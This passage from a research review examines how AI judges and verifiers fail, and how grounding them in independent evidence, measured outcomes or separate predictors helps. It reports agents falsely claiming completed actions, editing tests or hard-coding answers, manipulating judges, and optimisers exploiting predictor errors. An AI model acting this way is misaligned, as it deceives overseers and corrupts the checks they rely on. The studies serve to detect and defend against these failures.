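| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often didn't open it, and the last three models generally opened it but still gave more wrong answers. For GPT-5.6 Luna, some of the effect may come from the experiment's simple keyword search, which returns documents containing the suggested name when a query repeats it.

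No single instruction fixed all these failures. Telling the models to look for evidence against their leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points, although it opened contrary documents barely more often. The same instruction made MiniMax M2.5 open more contrary documents but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. It might be safer for the judge to search before it sees the policy's answer, much as Zhou's judge solved each problem before comparing answers.

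The judge should probably not start from the policy's search log either. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten earlier steps that led nowhere. Qwen3-Next then moved to a productive line of search in 23.5% of cases, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral steps. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of 4 to 17 percentage points. Describing the earlier work as somebody else's made no detectable difference.

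Giving the policy and the judge separate collections addresses the shared page more directly. Let c be the probability that the judge's collection contains the same false result that misled the policy. If the judge adopts such a result 68% of the time and otherwise catches the error, then

false-accept rate on these errors = 0.68 × c

With a shared collection, c is 1 and the rate is 68%. If half of the false results also appear in the judge's collection, the rate falls to 34%. In the earlier example, where 10% of claims have false results, the judge's errors would be independent of the policy's only if c fell to 0.1. The formula probably underestimates the rate, because when the judge's collection has nothing on a claim, the judge has to rely on what its base model learned, and the policy may have learned the same thing.

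Separate websites do not guarantee a low value of c. If two retailers copy their specifications from the same supplier, a wrong screen resolution for a television will appear on both sites. Measurements from a laboratory that tested the television itself are less likely to repeat the error. A developer can estimate c by using a hidden check to identify false claims that the policy found through search, then counting how many of them the judge's collection repeats.

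## A judge that finds the right evidence and overrules it

The agents that adopted false search results had received bad evidence, but a judge can also find good evidence, read it correctly and still give the wrong verdict because somebody has told it what to conclude. *Grounded but Not Immune*, by Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, measures how often this happens.

### One false sentence

The judges in the experiment had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. They could read the full transcript of the agent's work and use tools to inspect the result, for instance by running code or querying a database. The tasks came from five datasets, and automatic checkers supplied the correct verdicts.

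Each judge assessed every run three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the run three more times with one extra sentence in its instructions, to the effect that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. The sentence contained no evidence. The main measure was

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that the note made wrong / all verdicts that were correct without the note

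Verdicts that were already wrong don't count, because a note that contradicts a wrong verdict points to the right one. Including them would mix the damage with accidental corrections.

| Tasks | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Files | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Computer terminal | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software repairs | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
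| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Average | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |

Brown and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 40% of correct verdicts were overturned, which matches the average for Opus. Individual results range from 3% to 77%, though the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts, 36 of which were overturned.

The paper suggests that judges resist the note better when a test can settle the question. Software repairs, which have executable tests, have a lower average rate (22%) than file tasks (34%) or database tasks (50%). But web research has no such tests, and its average is 21%.

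High accuracy without the note did not keep a judge from being swayed by it. Opus was the most accurate of the four, at 76.3%, but fell to 47.0% when the note contradicted only its correct verdicts. Sonnet fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%. The expert's note overturned an average of 31% of correct verdicts, and a remark by someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run still overturned 11%.

### The database migration

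In one task, the agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge counted 200 new rows and confirmed that their identifiers ran from 60 to 259. It also checked that the fax field was empty, that every customer had the right support representative, and that a sample of records matched the source data. It passed the run with 99% confidence.

When the judge was given a note that an expert had found the run unsuccessful, it made similar checks and again found everything in order. It described the database evidence as clear, then counted the rows again to look for something that might explain the expert's opinion, and found nothing. In its final reasoning, it acknowledged strong evidence of success but added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." It marked the run as failed with 70% confidence.

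Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake. Suppose an expert catches every failed run but also wrongly fails a share f of the successful ones. If the judge considers success o times as likely as failure, then after hearing that the expert failed the run it should use

new odds of success = o × f

At 99% confidence, o is 99, so the judge should change its verdict only if the expert wrongly fails fewer than about one in 99 successful runs. If the judge has only its 75% accuracy rate to go on, the odds are 3 to 1, and it should defer to an expert who wrongly fails fewer than one in three successful runs. In the migration, the judge had counted the rows itself and had no information about the expert's record, so it had little reason to change its verdict.

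### How the verdicts changed

Three language models compared each harmful flip with the same judge's work without the note, and sorted the flips into three groups:

- **Over-trust.** The judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred, as in the migration. This accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's.
- **Hallucination.** One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the run on the invented ground that the official checker would look in a different folder.
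- **Under-investigation.** An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note of success, it never queried them and gave a rating of 95%.

The two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, had more flips in the last two groups. Three people classified 97 flips from all the judges without seeing the models' labels, and by majority vote they labeled 73% as over-trust. They labeled far fewer flips as hallucination than the models did.

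Over-trust includes cases where the judge applied a different standard to the same facts. One agent described a Chinese fiddle in a museum as a huqin. The museum calls it an erhu, which is a kind of huqin. The judge accepted "huqin" when it judged without the note, but called it factually incorrect when it had the note.

For the Claude judges, harmful flips became more common as the judge took more turns, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. For Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, they became less common (−0.12 and −0.27). Brown and colleagues conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not solve the problem. The correlations can't establish this, because the researchers did not control the number of turns. A judge may take extra turns because the note contradicts what it has found, as happened in the migration.

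### From an expert's note to the policy's own account

The researchers wrote the note, and judges from three model families deferred to it, so this experiment does not measure a shared blind spot. But deference could still cause a judge to repeat a policy's errors, even if the two have different base models. A policy that wrongly classifies a task as finished will usually report success, and a judge that accepts the report will make the same error.

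In a further test that comes closer to this situation, Sonnet marked which types of error a failed run contained, and a note attributed to an expert listed every type. When the note was in the judge's instructions, Sonnet marked 77% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note was a message inside the agent's transcript, it marked 43%, and repeating the note 25 times had no greater effect.

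The message still reported an expert's opinion, so the test doesn't show how far Sonnet would trust an agent's opinion of itself. Sonnet might trust that less, since in a related comparison the effect was 80% when the note named a domain expert as its source and 38% when it named an earlier AI judge.

The direction of the claim matters too, since a policy would normally report success. On four of the five datasets, notes of success overturned fewer correct verdicts than notes of failure. For web research, the figures were 14% and 53%. Software repairs were the exception, at 36% and 21%. Suppose a judge would otherwise approve 20% of wrong outputs, and the policy's report overturns 14% of its correct rejections. The false-accept rate then rises to

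0.20 + 0.80 × 0.14 = 31%

Direct evidence on whether an agent's own account sways a judge is mixed. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent's manipulative reasoning raised two older judges' estimates of its success to about 20 percentage points above the true rate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a randomised test with 2,100 combinations of coding agent and software issue. Judges saw the agent's code alone, with its own final message, or with its message about another issue. The agent's own message had no clear average effect, though it may have helped some agents and hurt others.

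Brown and colleagues also raise the possibility of self-preference. Sonnet produced the runs for the terminal and software tasks, and as a judge it changed fewer correct verdicts on them than Opus did. This is weak evidence, because Sonnet also changed fewer than Opus on the other three datasets.

On the two datasets with its own runs, Sonnet kept 136 of the 144 verdicts it had got wrong without the note, even though the note pointed to the right answer. On the other three datasets, it kept 30 of 103. A judge that shares the policy's blind spots might behave this way, but the tasks also differ, and a fair test would need another model's runs on the same tasks.

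*AgentLens* (2026) provides such a comparison for preferences between agents. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of runs, each pair containing one run from each model. They picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. Each judge favoured its own family's agent in 18% of all comparisons, and the rival's agent in 5%. Half of this bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with.

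### Telling the judge to ignore the note

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet. They also measured helpful flips, the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected. The last column below combines both rates for a judge that is right 75% of the time and always receives a note contradicting its verdict.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
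| None | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| A warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 74% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 72% |
| A second check that each failing verdict cites an observed failure | 16% | 29% | 70% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for every criterion | 16% | 19% | 68% |

The one-line warning works best, although it removes more than half of the helpful flips. Requiring citations does slightly worse than doing nothing. The balance between harmful and helpful flips depends on how often the judge defers. In the main experiment, Sonnet's 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones nearly cancelled out.

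About a third of the helpful flips across the four judges came from better investigation. In one case, a web page listing a director's favourite films was inaccessible, and the judge without a note assumed that the agent had reported the list correctly. With a note of failure, the judge found an archived copy and saw that one of the films the agent reported was not on the list. Another 29% of the helpful flips came from the judge deferring to a note that happened to be right.

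Brown and colleagues therefore want judges to test an earlier opinion against the evidence instead of ignoring that opinion. They caution that their results for the warning are optimistic, because they wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would receive.

### Separating the investigator from the verifier

A developer can hide misleading text from the model that checks the evidence instead of warning the judge about it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study of software security in which hiding unverifiable code comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

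*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to judges with a system called Sauron. An investigator searches the agent's transcript and the environment's final state, then proposes claims, citing the exact source location for each. A program checks simple claims, such as whether a stored savings goal is $20,000. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage. The investigator then proposes a verdict, and the system accepts it only if the verified claims support it.

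In the migration case, an investigator swayed by the expert's note would have had to cite a source for the failure, and the database contained none. The protection would be weaker if the note were in the agent's transcript. The checker could correctly confirm that the transcript reports an expert's opinion, and only the final step could reject that opinion as grounds for a verdict. Separation would also help little in the fiddle case, because both verdicts rested on the same true facts.

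Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's verdicts with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria from 100 runs of a personal assistant. Sauron caught 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of its rejections were right. Gandalf, the strongest rival judge, scored 94% and 90% on the same measures. The study did not test Sauron with a false expert note.

Sauron also did well on runs with inserted faults, including reports of actions the agent had never taken. It detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of matching runs without them. Gandalf detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%, even with the full transcript.

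Separate checking explains only part of this performance. Removing it lowered Sauron's F1 score from 0.96 to 0.93, while removing access to the transcript lowered the score by 0.15. F1 combines the share of unmet criteria caught with the share of rejections that are right. The transcript may contain misleading claims, but it is also the only record of many of the agent's actions.

The investigator and the checker also use the same base model, so a passage that misleads one may mislead the other. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written by the agent can still mislead the checker, and they have not tested Sauron against a policy trained to exploit it.

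A policy's account can also influence how the judge interprets the task. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one model call to write the acceptance criteria from only the task and the initial environment, much as Zhou's judge solved each problem before comparing answers. This prevents the agent from reducing the goal to passing the tests it was given. Other model calls propose, run and review the checks, and a fixed program computes the verdict from their findings.

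Sun and colleagues used the system to choose among five attempts at each of 36 terminal tasks on which some attempts had succeeded and others failed. It ranked a successful attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model to score transcripts. A tie for first counted as a success if any tied attempt was correct, which may favour a system with only a few possible verdicts. The checks took tens of minutes per attempt, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of writing the criteria separately.

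On two of the six tasks it missed, the system approved a failed attempt by relying on the agent's own results. A similar error occurred when an agent looking for the fifth most similar document in a collection ranked the documents incorrectly. The system checked the answer against that ranking and approved it. You et al. warn that a verdict can look well supported even when the evidence behind it has such failures. With a stronger model in every role, the system avoided the ranking error but still approved a faulty database repair, because it used the agent's repaired database as the reference.

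## A judge that reads measured outcomes instead of the policy's account

For some tasks, a judge can use measured outcomes as its reference instead of the agent's own work. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edits a website's sign-up page to increase sign-ups. They had seen a deployed agent approve all 57 of its evaluated work cycles over six weeks while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat.

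### Three ways to decide which edits to keep

In each cycle, the agent changes the page's text, its layout or the steps a visitor goes through, and explains why this should bring more sign-ups. A gate then either keeps the edit or restores the previous version. Park and Choi compared three gates:

- The agent's own claim. If the agent made an edit and gave a reason for it, the edit stays.
- A stronger model. It reads the agent's summary, the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions tell it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warn that decorative additions can bloat a page and cost sign-ups.
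- A count of sign-ups from simulated visitors. The edit stays only if the count rises.

The simulator extracts four features from the page and gives each visitor a probability of signing up. It uses a weighted logistic formula, which has the general form

P(sign-up) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = w₀ + w₁ × button + w₂ × page size + w₃ × steps + w₄ × text length

Here "button" records whether the page has a clear sign-up button, and the weights w determine how much each feature matters. The random draws for the visitors are the same in every cycle of a run, so the count changes only when the page does. Hindsight simulation used a language model to imagine the outcome, but this setup does not.

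Each of the three gates had three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The page started with about 33 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but in 30 of them (56%) sign-ups stayed the same or fell. The table gives the results for each gate, with counts calculated from the reported rates.

| Gate | Useless or harmful edits accepted | Improvements rejected | Share of accepted edits that were useless or harmful | Average peak sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
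|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| A stronger model | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| The simulator's count | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 0% | 113 | 113 |

In one run under the first gate, the agent raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing two steps, adding a clear button and then removing a third step. It then added praise from users, an email field and a testimonial. Each looked like a sensible improvement but lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91.

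The stronger model's false-accept rate was 40%, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. But the experiment included only 18 edits. A judge that accepted nine of them at random would do at least as well about a third of the time, so the experiment can't show whether the model could tell good edits from bad ones.

### What the files did not contain

The stronger model accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the banner seemed to make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had grown. The model also rejected two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups, because it judged that they might break links.

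The judge could measure the page's size and count its words, but it had no access to the weights. If an edit makes the button clearer and the page larger, the edit's net effect depends on w₁ and w₂. The judge could infer the direction of one effect from the warning about bloat, but not the effect's size. Because the researchers had chosen the weights, no model could work them out from the files, and a more capable judge or one from another family would also have had to guess.

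Park and Choi tested this explanation with a second task, in which success meant meeting five listed requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no errors, accepting every edit that met a further requirement and rejecting the rest. In an earlier version of the experiment, which cut off part of the judge's input, 17% of the edits it accepted on this task were useless. Relying on the agent's own claim still worked poorly, and half of the edits accepted that way achieved nothing.

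The second task is also easier, because checking a list takes less judgement than predicting what visitors will do. A more direct test would give the judge the simulator's weights on the original task and see whether its errors disappear.

### Returning only accept or reject

Besides filtering out bad edits, the simulator's gate showed the agent the new number of sign-ups and how much that number had changed, which might have helped the agent choose better edits. To separate the two effects, Park and Choi ran a variant that returned only "accepted" or "rejected".

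The final count averaged 110 in this variant (range 104 to 122) and 113 when the agent received the numbers (range 92 to 130). The share of proposed edits that were useless or harmful was also similar, at 50% and 56%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from basing the decision on the count. However, the agent could still learn from each verdict whether sign-ups rose, and three runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the numbers.

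Another reason to withhold the numbers is that an agent that receives exact counts could, over many cycles, work out the weights and tailor its edits to the simulator. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a similar gate for agents that revise themselves, in which a fixed audit compares the old and new versions and the agent sees neither the test cases nor the scores.

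### Missing information and shared bias

A judge may approve a policy's errors because both models have the same bias, or because the judge lacks the information to find them. Using a different model as the judge might help with shared bias, but a judge that lacks information needs new evidence.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes a case where most of the evidence was available. Customer-service agents told users they had completed actions, such as processing a refund, that did not appear in the database. Five models judged transcripts of these conversations. Advani measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one; guessing would score 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, and three that also received the full task specification did no better. A simple classifier based on words and phrases reached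 0.83.

Advani concludes that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it". The judges tended to treat confident wording as a sign of success, whatever had happened. But the classifier had learned from labelled examples which wording accompanies failure, and the judges had not, so missing information may still explain some of the gap between them.

Removing text from a judge's input can help when the problem is a misleading account. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), three open-weight judges that received a video-making agent's account of its work accepted 78% to 90% of clips in which the requested event was visibly missing. Restricting each check to the evidence that could settle it removed the problem. The same restriction would not have helped the judge of the sign-up page, because no file contained the weights.

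Missing information can also produce shared errors. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had models predict the results of real A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and compares how the versions perform. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells such predictions, so the poor results run against its interest. Dooskin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On 330 tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.14 against the real winners. On a subset of 159 tests, it scored 0.21 and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.18. The two models scored 0.74 against each other.

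Fifteen experienced practitioners did no better, picking the winner 48.5% of the time on 50 tests, and their average agreement with one another was 0.53. It is hard to tell from screenshots which page will win, so models and people seem to rely on the same ideas about what ought to work. If a policy edits pages according to those ideas, a judge that relies on them too will usually approve the edits, even if the policy and the judge come from different developers.

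General advice from a web search would probably not substitute for measured outcomes. When Dooskin predicted each test's winner from how similar changes had fared in other tests, the kappa was only 0.015.

In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed what it could read. In two test environments, the judge found 53% of the harms the agent had caused when it read the agent's record and 91% when it inspected the files or browser data the agent had left behind. Together, the two methods found 94%. In a third environment, reading the record found 67%, inspecting the results found 64%, and the two together found 77%. Inspection also raised more false alarms there, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs compared with 6 for reading the record. The two methods often missed different harms, even though they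 used the same model.

### Why a model can catch cheating in code

A finding from programming appears to conflict with Park and Choi's. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or changing the tests. GPT-5 judged the submissions of two agents from only the problem statement and the final code. On problems with unambiguous requirements, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. Hidden tests added little, and three flawed shortcuts passed them.

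Park and Choi argue that the findings agree, because anyone who reads a program containing a list of expected answers can see the cheating. GPT-5's two known misses fit this explanation. Both involved a problem with an incorrect test that the judge had not seen, so a program written to satisfy that test could look like an honest mistake.

The evidence here is also limited. Only 12 of 308 submissions involved cheating, and the reported rates imply that about four of those were on unambiguous problems. Gabor and colleagues also did not check every submission that no method had flagged. They expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger programs with more complex goals.

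### Keeping the count out of the agent's reach

The count is useful only if the agent cannot alter it. Park and Choi ran the agent and the simulator in separate containers (isolated software environments) on two networks with no route between them. The simulator could read the page files but not change them, and the agent had no access to the sign-up records.

They tested the barrier before every run by placing a secret string on the simulator's network. The host computer had to retrieve the string, to prove that the server was working. The agent's container had to fail both to retrieve the string, even with the server's exact address, and to read the records through its own file system. After each cycle, a program searched the agent's output and files for the string and would have stopped the experiment if it had appeared, but it never appeared. Some routes around the barrier remain possible,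 such as a link in the shared folder that points the simulator to a different file.

Isolation protects the sign-up count but cannot make it a good measure. In one cycle, the agent removed the step that verifies a visitor's email address, which would have added seven sign-ups. The stronger model rejected the edit because it would inflate the number of unverified accounts. The results count the rejection as an error, though many site owners would agree with the judge. If we count the edit as harmful, the judge wrongly rejected two of seven improvements and accepted four of eleven bad edits.

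Park and Choi call their paper a preliminary draft. It covers one agent and one open-ended task, and its simulated visitors respond to only four features. With different weights on those features, some of the testimonials and banners might have counted as improvements. Their draft plan defined a failure as an accepted edit that left the count exactly unchanged. They later widened this to include edits that lowered the count. Under the original definition, all three gates would have had a failure rate of zero.

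The gate's perfect score in the simulator was guaranteed, because the gate used the same count that defined an improvement. Counts of real visitors would vary by chance. Suppose 10% of visitors sign up on the old page and 11% would on the new one. If 1,000 visitors see each version, the new page will get no more sign-ups than the old one in about 23% of tests, and a gate that requires a higher count will reject it. With 10,000 visitors per version, this falls to about 1%. These errors come from who happened to visit, so they are independent of the policy's mistakes.

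### Deciding before there is an outcome

A consequence judge often has to decide before the outcome can be observed. A website owner can try an edit and undo it, but a patient cannot take a drug combination just to find out whether the advice was safe. In such cases, the judge has to predict the outcome using information from past outcomes.

Such data may help a great deal. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that Squoosh had trained on records of how people browse websites. For each of 318 past A/B tests, the model simulated 1,000 shoppers on each version of the page and predicted whether the old page won, the new page won or the result was inconclusive. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 62% for the best general-purpose model and 43% for always choosing the new page. This is a company's test of its own product, and the overlap between the tested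 sites and the training data is unknown. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the browsing data from the effect of simulating so many shoppers.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines when predicted outcomes can replace real ones. It uses 417 tests from the news site Upworthy in which only one of two headlines was a question. Phrasing the headline as a question lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. After calibration on real click rates, the best estimate was a fall of 0.079 points, close enough to the real effect for chance to explain the difference.

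Calibration assumes that the predictions capture every way the change affects people, and that the relation between predictions and real outcomes stays the same in the new case. Past data can refute the first assumption but cannot confirm it for a new kind of change. In one of Persson and colleagues' simulations, a calibration learned from two older versions of a treatment underestimated the effect of a third by 0.14, when the true effect was 0.72, because the third worked partly in a way the predictions did not reflect. A judge calibrated on past outcomes risks the same error when the policy proposes something new.

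Judging long-term results requires a further assumption. Even a judge that correctly predicts how many people will sign up for a service must assume that sign-ups indicate how many will still use it a year later.

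## A domain model as the judge in drug design

Drug designers also have to choose before they can observe an outcome, because a laboratory can make and test only a few of the molecules that a computer can propose. A generator (the policy) proposes molecules, and a domain model (the judge) predicts whether each one will act on a particular protein. The generator learns to produce molecules with high scores. Physical simulation is generally accurate but can take a lot of computing, so designers frequently use predictors trained on earlier results instead, as *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025) explains.

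Such a predictor can be much simpler than a language model. A random forest, for example, is a collection of decision trees that vote on whether a molecule is active. The generator and the forest share no base model, so if the forest gives high scores to too many bad molecules, the cause must be the search for high scores or the data.

### One predictor to guide the search and two to check it

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues studied this problem in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). For each of three proteins, they took a public set of several hundred molecules and split it at random into two parts with the same proportion of active molecules. They then trained three random forests of the same design:

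- The optimisation predictor learned from the first part, and its score guided the search.
- The model control learned from the same part but started from a different random seed, which changes the random choices made in building the trees.
- The data control learned from the second part.

Each predictor's score is the share of its trees that classify the molecule as active. The three predictors were about equally accurate, and chemists usually treat such predictors as interchangeable. But as three search methods raised the optimisation score, the two control scores lagged behind and sometimes fell. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) repeated the experiment with similar results.

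The gap between the optimisation score and the data control has two parts:

optimisation − data control = (optimisation − model control) + (model control − data control)

The first part of the gap measures the quirks of one forest, because both predictors in that comparison learned from the same molecules. The second part measures patterns that hold in one sample of molecules but not in the other. If the three scores were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, for example, the forest's quirks would account for 0.2 of the gap and the sample's patterns for 0.3.

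Renz and colleagues concluded that the search exploited both kinds of bias. They suggested stopping it when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues point out that this requires withholding a large part of the data from the predictor that guides the search, which makes that predictor worse and may be impossible when data are scarce.

### Disagreement before the search began

Langevin and colleagues also disputed the explanation, which assumes that the three predictors would give similar scores to promising molecules that no search had produced. To test this assumption, they held out a tenth of each dataset, trained the predictors on the rest and compared their scores on the held-out molecules. Few of these scored highly, so the researchers added about ten times as many close variants, made by standard chemical substitutions.

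The optimisation predictor and the data control already disagreed, and the gap between their scores grew with the optimisation score. For the highest-scoring molecules, the gap averaged about 0.3 in all three datasets. For EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target, the best molecules had optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 but data-control scores below 0.2. The EGFR dataset had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active.

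Langevin and colleagues then calculated the control scores to expect if the search exploited no bias. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores from the set-aside molecules with similar optimisation scores. The actual control scores never fell below the range that contained 95% of these draws, so the earlier disagreement could account for the whole gap. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the search exploited no bias. A modest extra gap could also go undetected if the range is wide.

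Choosing the highest scores is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose a score is the molecule's true value plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with variances V and E. Then

expected true value = average + V / (V + E) × (score − average)

If the variance of the judge's errors equals the variance of the molecules' true values, a molecule that scores 2 units above average is expected to be only 1 unit above average in reality, and the other unit is error. The expected error grows as the search finds higher scores, even though the judge's errors were initially unrelated to the generator. Renz and colleagues blame the search and Langevin and colleagues blame the predictors, but in either case the highest-scoring molecules will, on average, be worse than predicted.

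Langevin and colleagues also ran the search on two tasks where the predictors agreed beforehand, and the gap almost disappeared. For one task, they made the forests less sensitive to individual molecules by using more trees and requiring at least three molecules in each final group. For the other, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two parts of the data. The pairing made the predictors agree, but it also made the data control less independent, because the data control was trained on molecules similar to those used to train the optimisation predictor. In both tasks the search started from the set-aside molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random selection from a large database.

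Agreement among the predictors did not guarantee sensible chemistry. In the task with paired molecules, one search method produced long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds and repeated nitrogen-rich rings, which are unlike any practical drug. Nothing in the control scores indicated a problem. Predictors with no base model in common can evidently still make the same mistake, perhaps because neither part of the data contained such structures.

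### A larger reference model

In *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, Medina and Janet (2026) found the same problem with newer models. Their generator wrote molecules as text. A neural network trained on 800 molecules guided the search by predicting each generated molecule's activity against EGFR. A second network of the same design, trained on about 36,000 molecules, served as the reference.

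The smaller model overestimated activity by about 0.9 units on average compared with the reference. The scale is logarithmic, so a molecule with this error would need about eight times the predicted concentration to have the same effect. The gap widened during the search because the smaller model's scores rose strongly and the reference scores did not. Only half of the distinct core structures that were hits under the smaller model were also hits under the reference.

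Medina and Janet tried two ways of using the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty. Adding low uncertainty to the generator's goals barely changed the number of false hits. Giving molecules with uncertain predictions less influence on the generator's training worked better. The share of confirmed hits rose from 0.50 to 0.75, and their number nearly doubled. They suggest that the first method distorts the goal, since confidence in a prediction is not a desirable property of a molecule.

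The reference is also a model, and the 800 molecules came from its training data. The judge and the reference may therefore share errors, and the real overestimate could be larger than 0.9. In another test, which had no reference, Medina and Janet counted a hit as true if the judge's own confidence procedure classified it only as active. That test measures the judge's confidence rather than its accuracy.

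Another test added random noise to a chemical property that a program can calculate exactly, with more noise for molecules further from a chosen dataset. The generator drifted without any help toward molecules near the dataset, where the scores were more reliable. Random noise probably gave it no consistent errors to exploit, whereas a trained predictor tends to make the same error on similar molecules, so a generator can learn to produce them.

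Keeping the search near known molecules can limit the damage. In *PairIT* (2026), a generator improves a given starting molecule. Without a penalty for straying from that molecule, the generator collapsed to what the paper calls "property model-fooling attractors", which bore almost no resemblance to it. A strong penalty restored the resemblance and kept activity high. But such a penalty also excludes some of the unfamiliar molecules that the search may have been meant to find.

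Scoring with other predictors can show whether a result depends on one model. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers kept the generated molecules fixed and rescored them with different types of predictor. The comparison between generators held up. But all the predictors learned from the same training data, so this test corresponds to the model control and does not detect errors in the data.

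### Compounds that nobody tested

Even a data control has a weakness if both parts of the data come from the same history. Chemists have long avoided some kinds of molecule they expected to be toxic, so these molecules often have no test results. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) argues that generators can now propose them again, and that safety predictors have little evidence for judging them. A random split of the existing results can't expose this problem, because the same molecules are missing from both parts.

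Dunn and Beltran divide the difference between a predictor's error in use and its measured error into three terms:

error in use − measured error = change in biological context + change in proposed molecules + effect of past selection

The context changes if, for instance, patients receive a different dose. The second term arises because a generator proposes different molecules than chemists did. The third arises because only some of the chemists' proposals produced a test result. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this selection by giving more weight to results from rarely tested kinds of molecule. But if a rule excluded every molecule of some kind, there are no results to weight, and the predictor's measured accuracy will not drop to reflect the gap.

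This is a conceptual argument without an experiment. Dunn and Beltran also caution that an untested molecule isn't necessarily dangerous. Chemists may have failed to make it, lost interest for commercial reasons, or tested it and kept the results private. They recommend finding out why each group of molecules has no results before deciding how far to trust a predictor on it. For groups that a safety rule excluded, only new evidence can settle how far to trust the predictor.

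### Robots and verifiers they never trained on

Robotics has a similar problem, since a robot's policy often learns from a verifier, a model that scores its behaviour. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers and recommends scoring the policy's attempts twice, once with the verifier that trained it and once with a panel of verifiers it never trained on. At each stage of training, the developer takes the attempts that the first verifier passed and reports what share the panel rejects.

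Wan and colleagues also propose a measure of how much of an improvement is real:

gain that transfers = panel's gain / training verifier's gain

If the training verifier's score rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the panel's from 0.45 to 0.55, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. A negative value means the panel's score fell while the training score rose. Wan and colleagues advise reporting both gains alongside the ratio, because it becomes unstable when the training verifier's gain is small.

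The control predictors of Renz and colleagues are a panel of this kind, but we know how its members differ. Wan and colleagues require only that the policy never trained on the panel. This allows a panel that learned from the same data as the training verifier, which would work like Renz and colleagues' model control and could confirm a false gain. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, judges that played no part in training also accepted more wrong answers after it.

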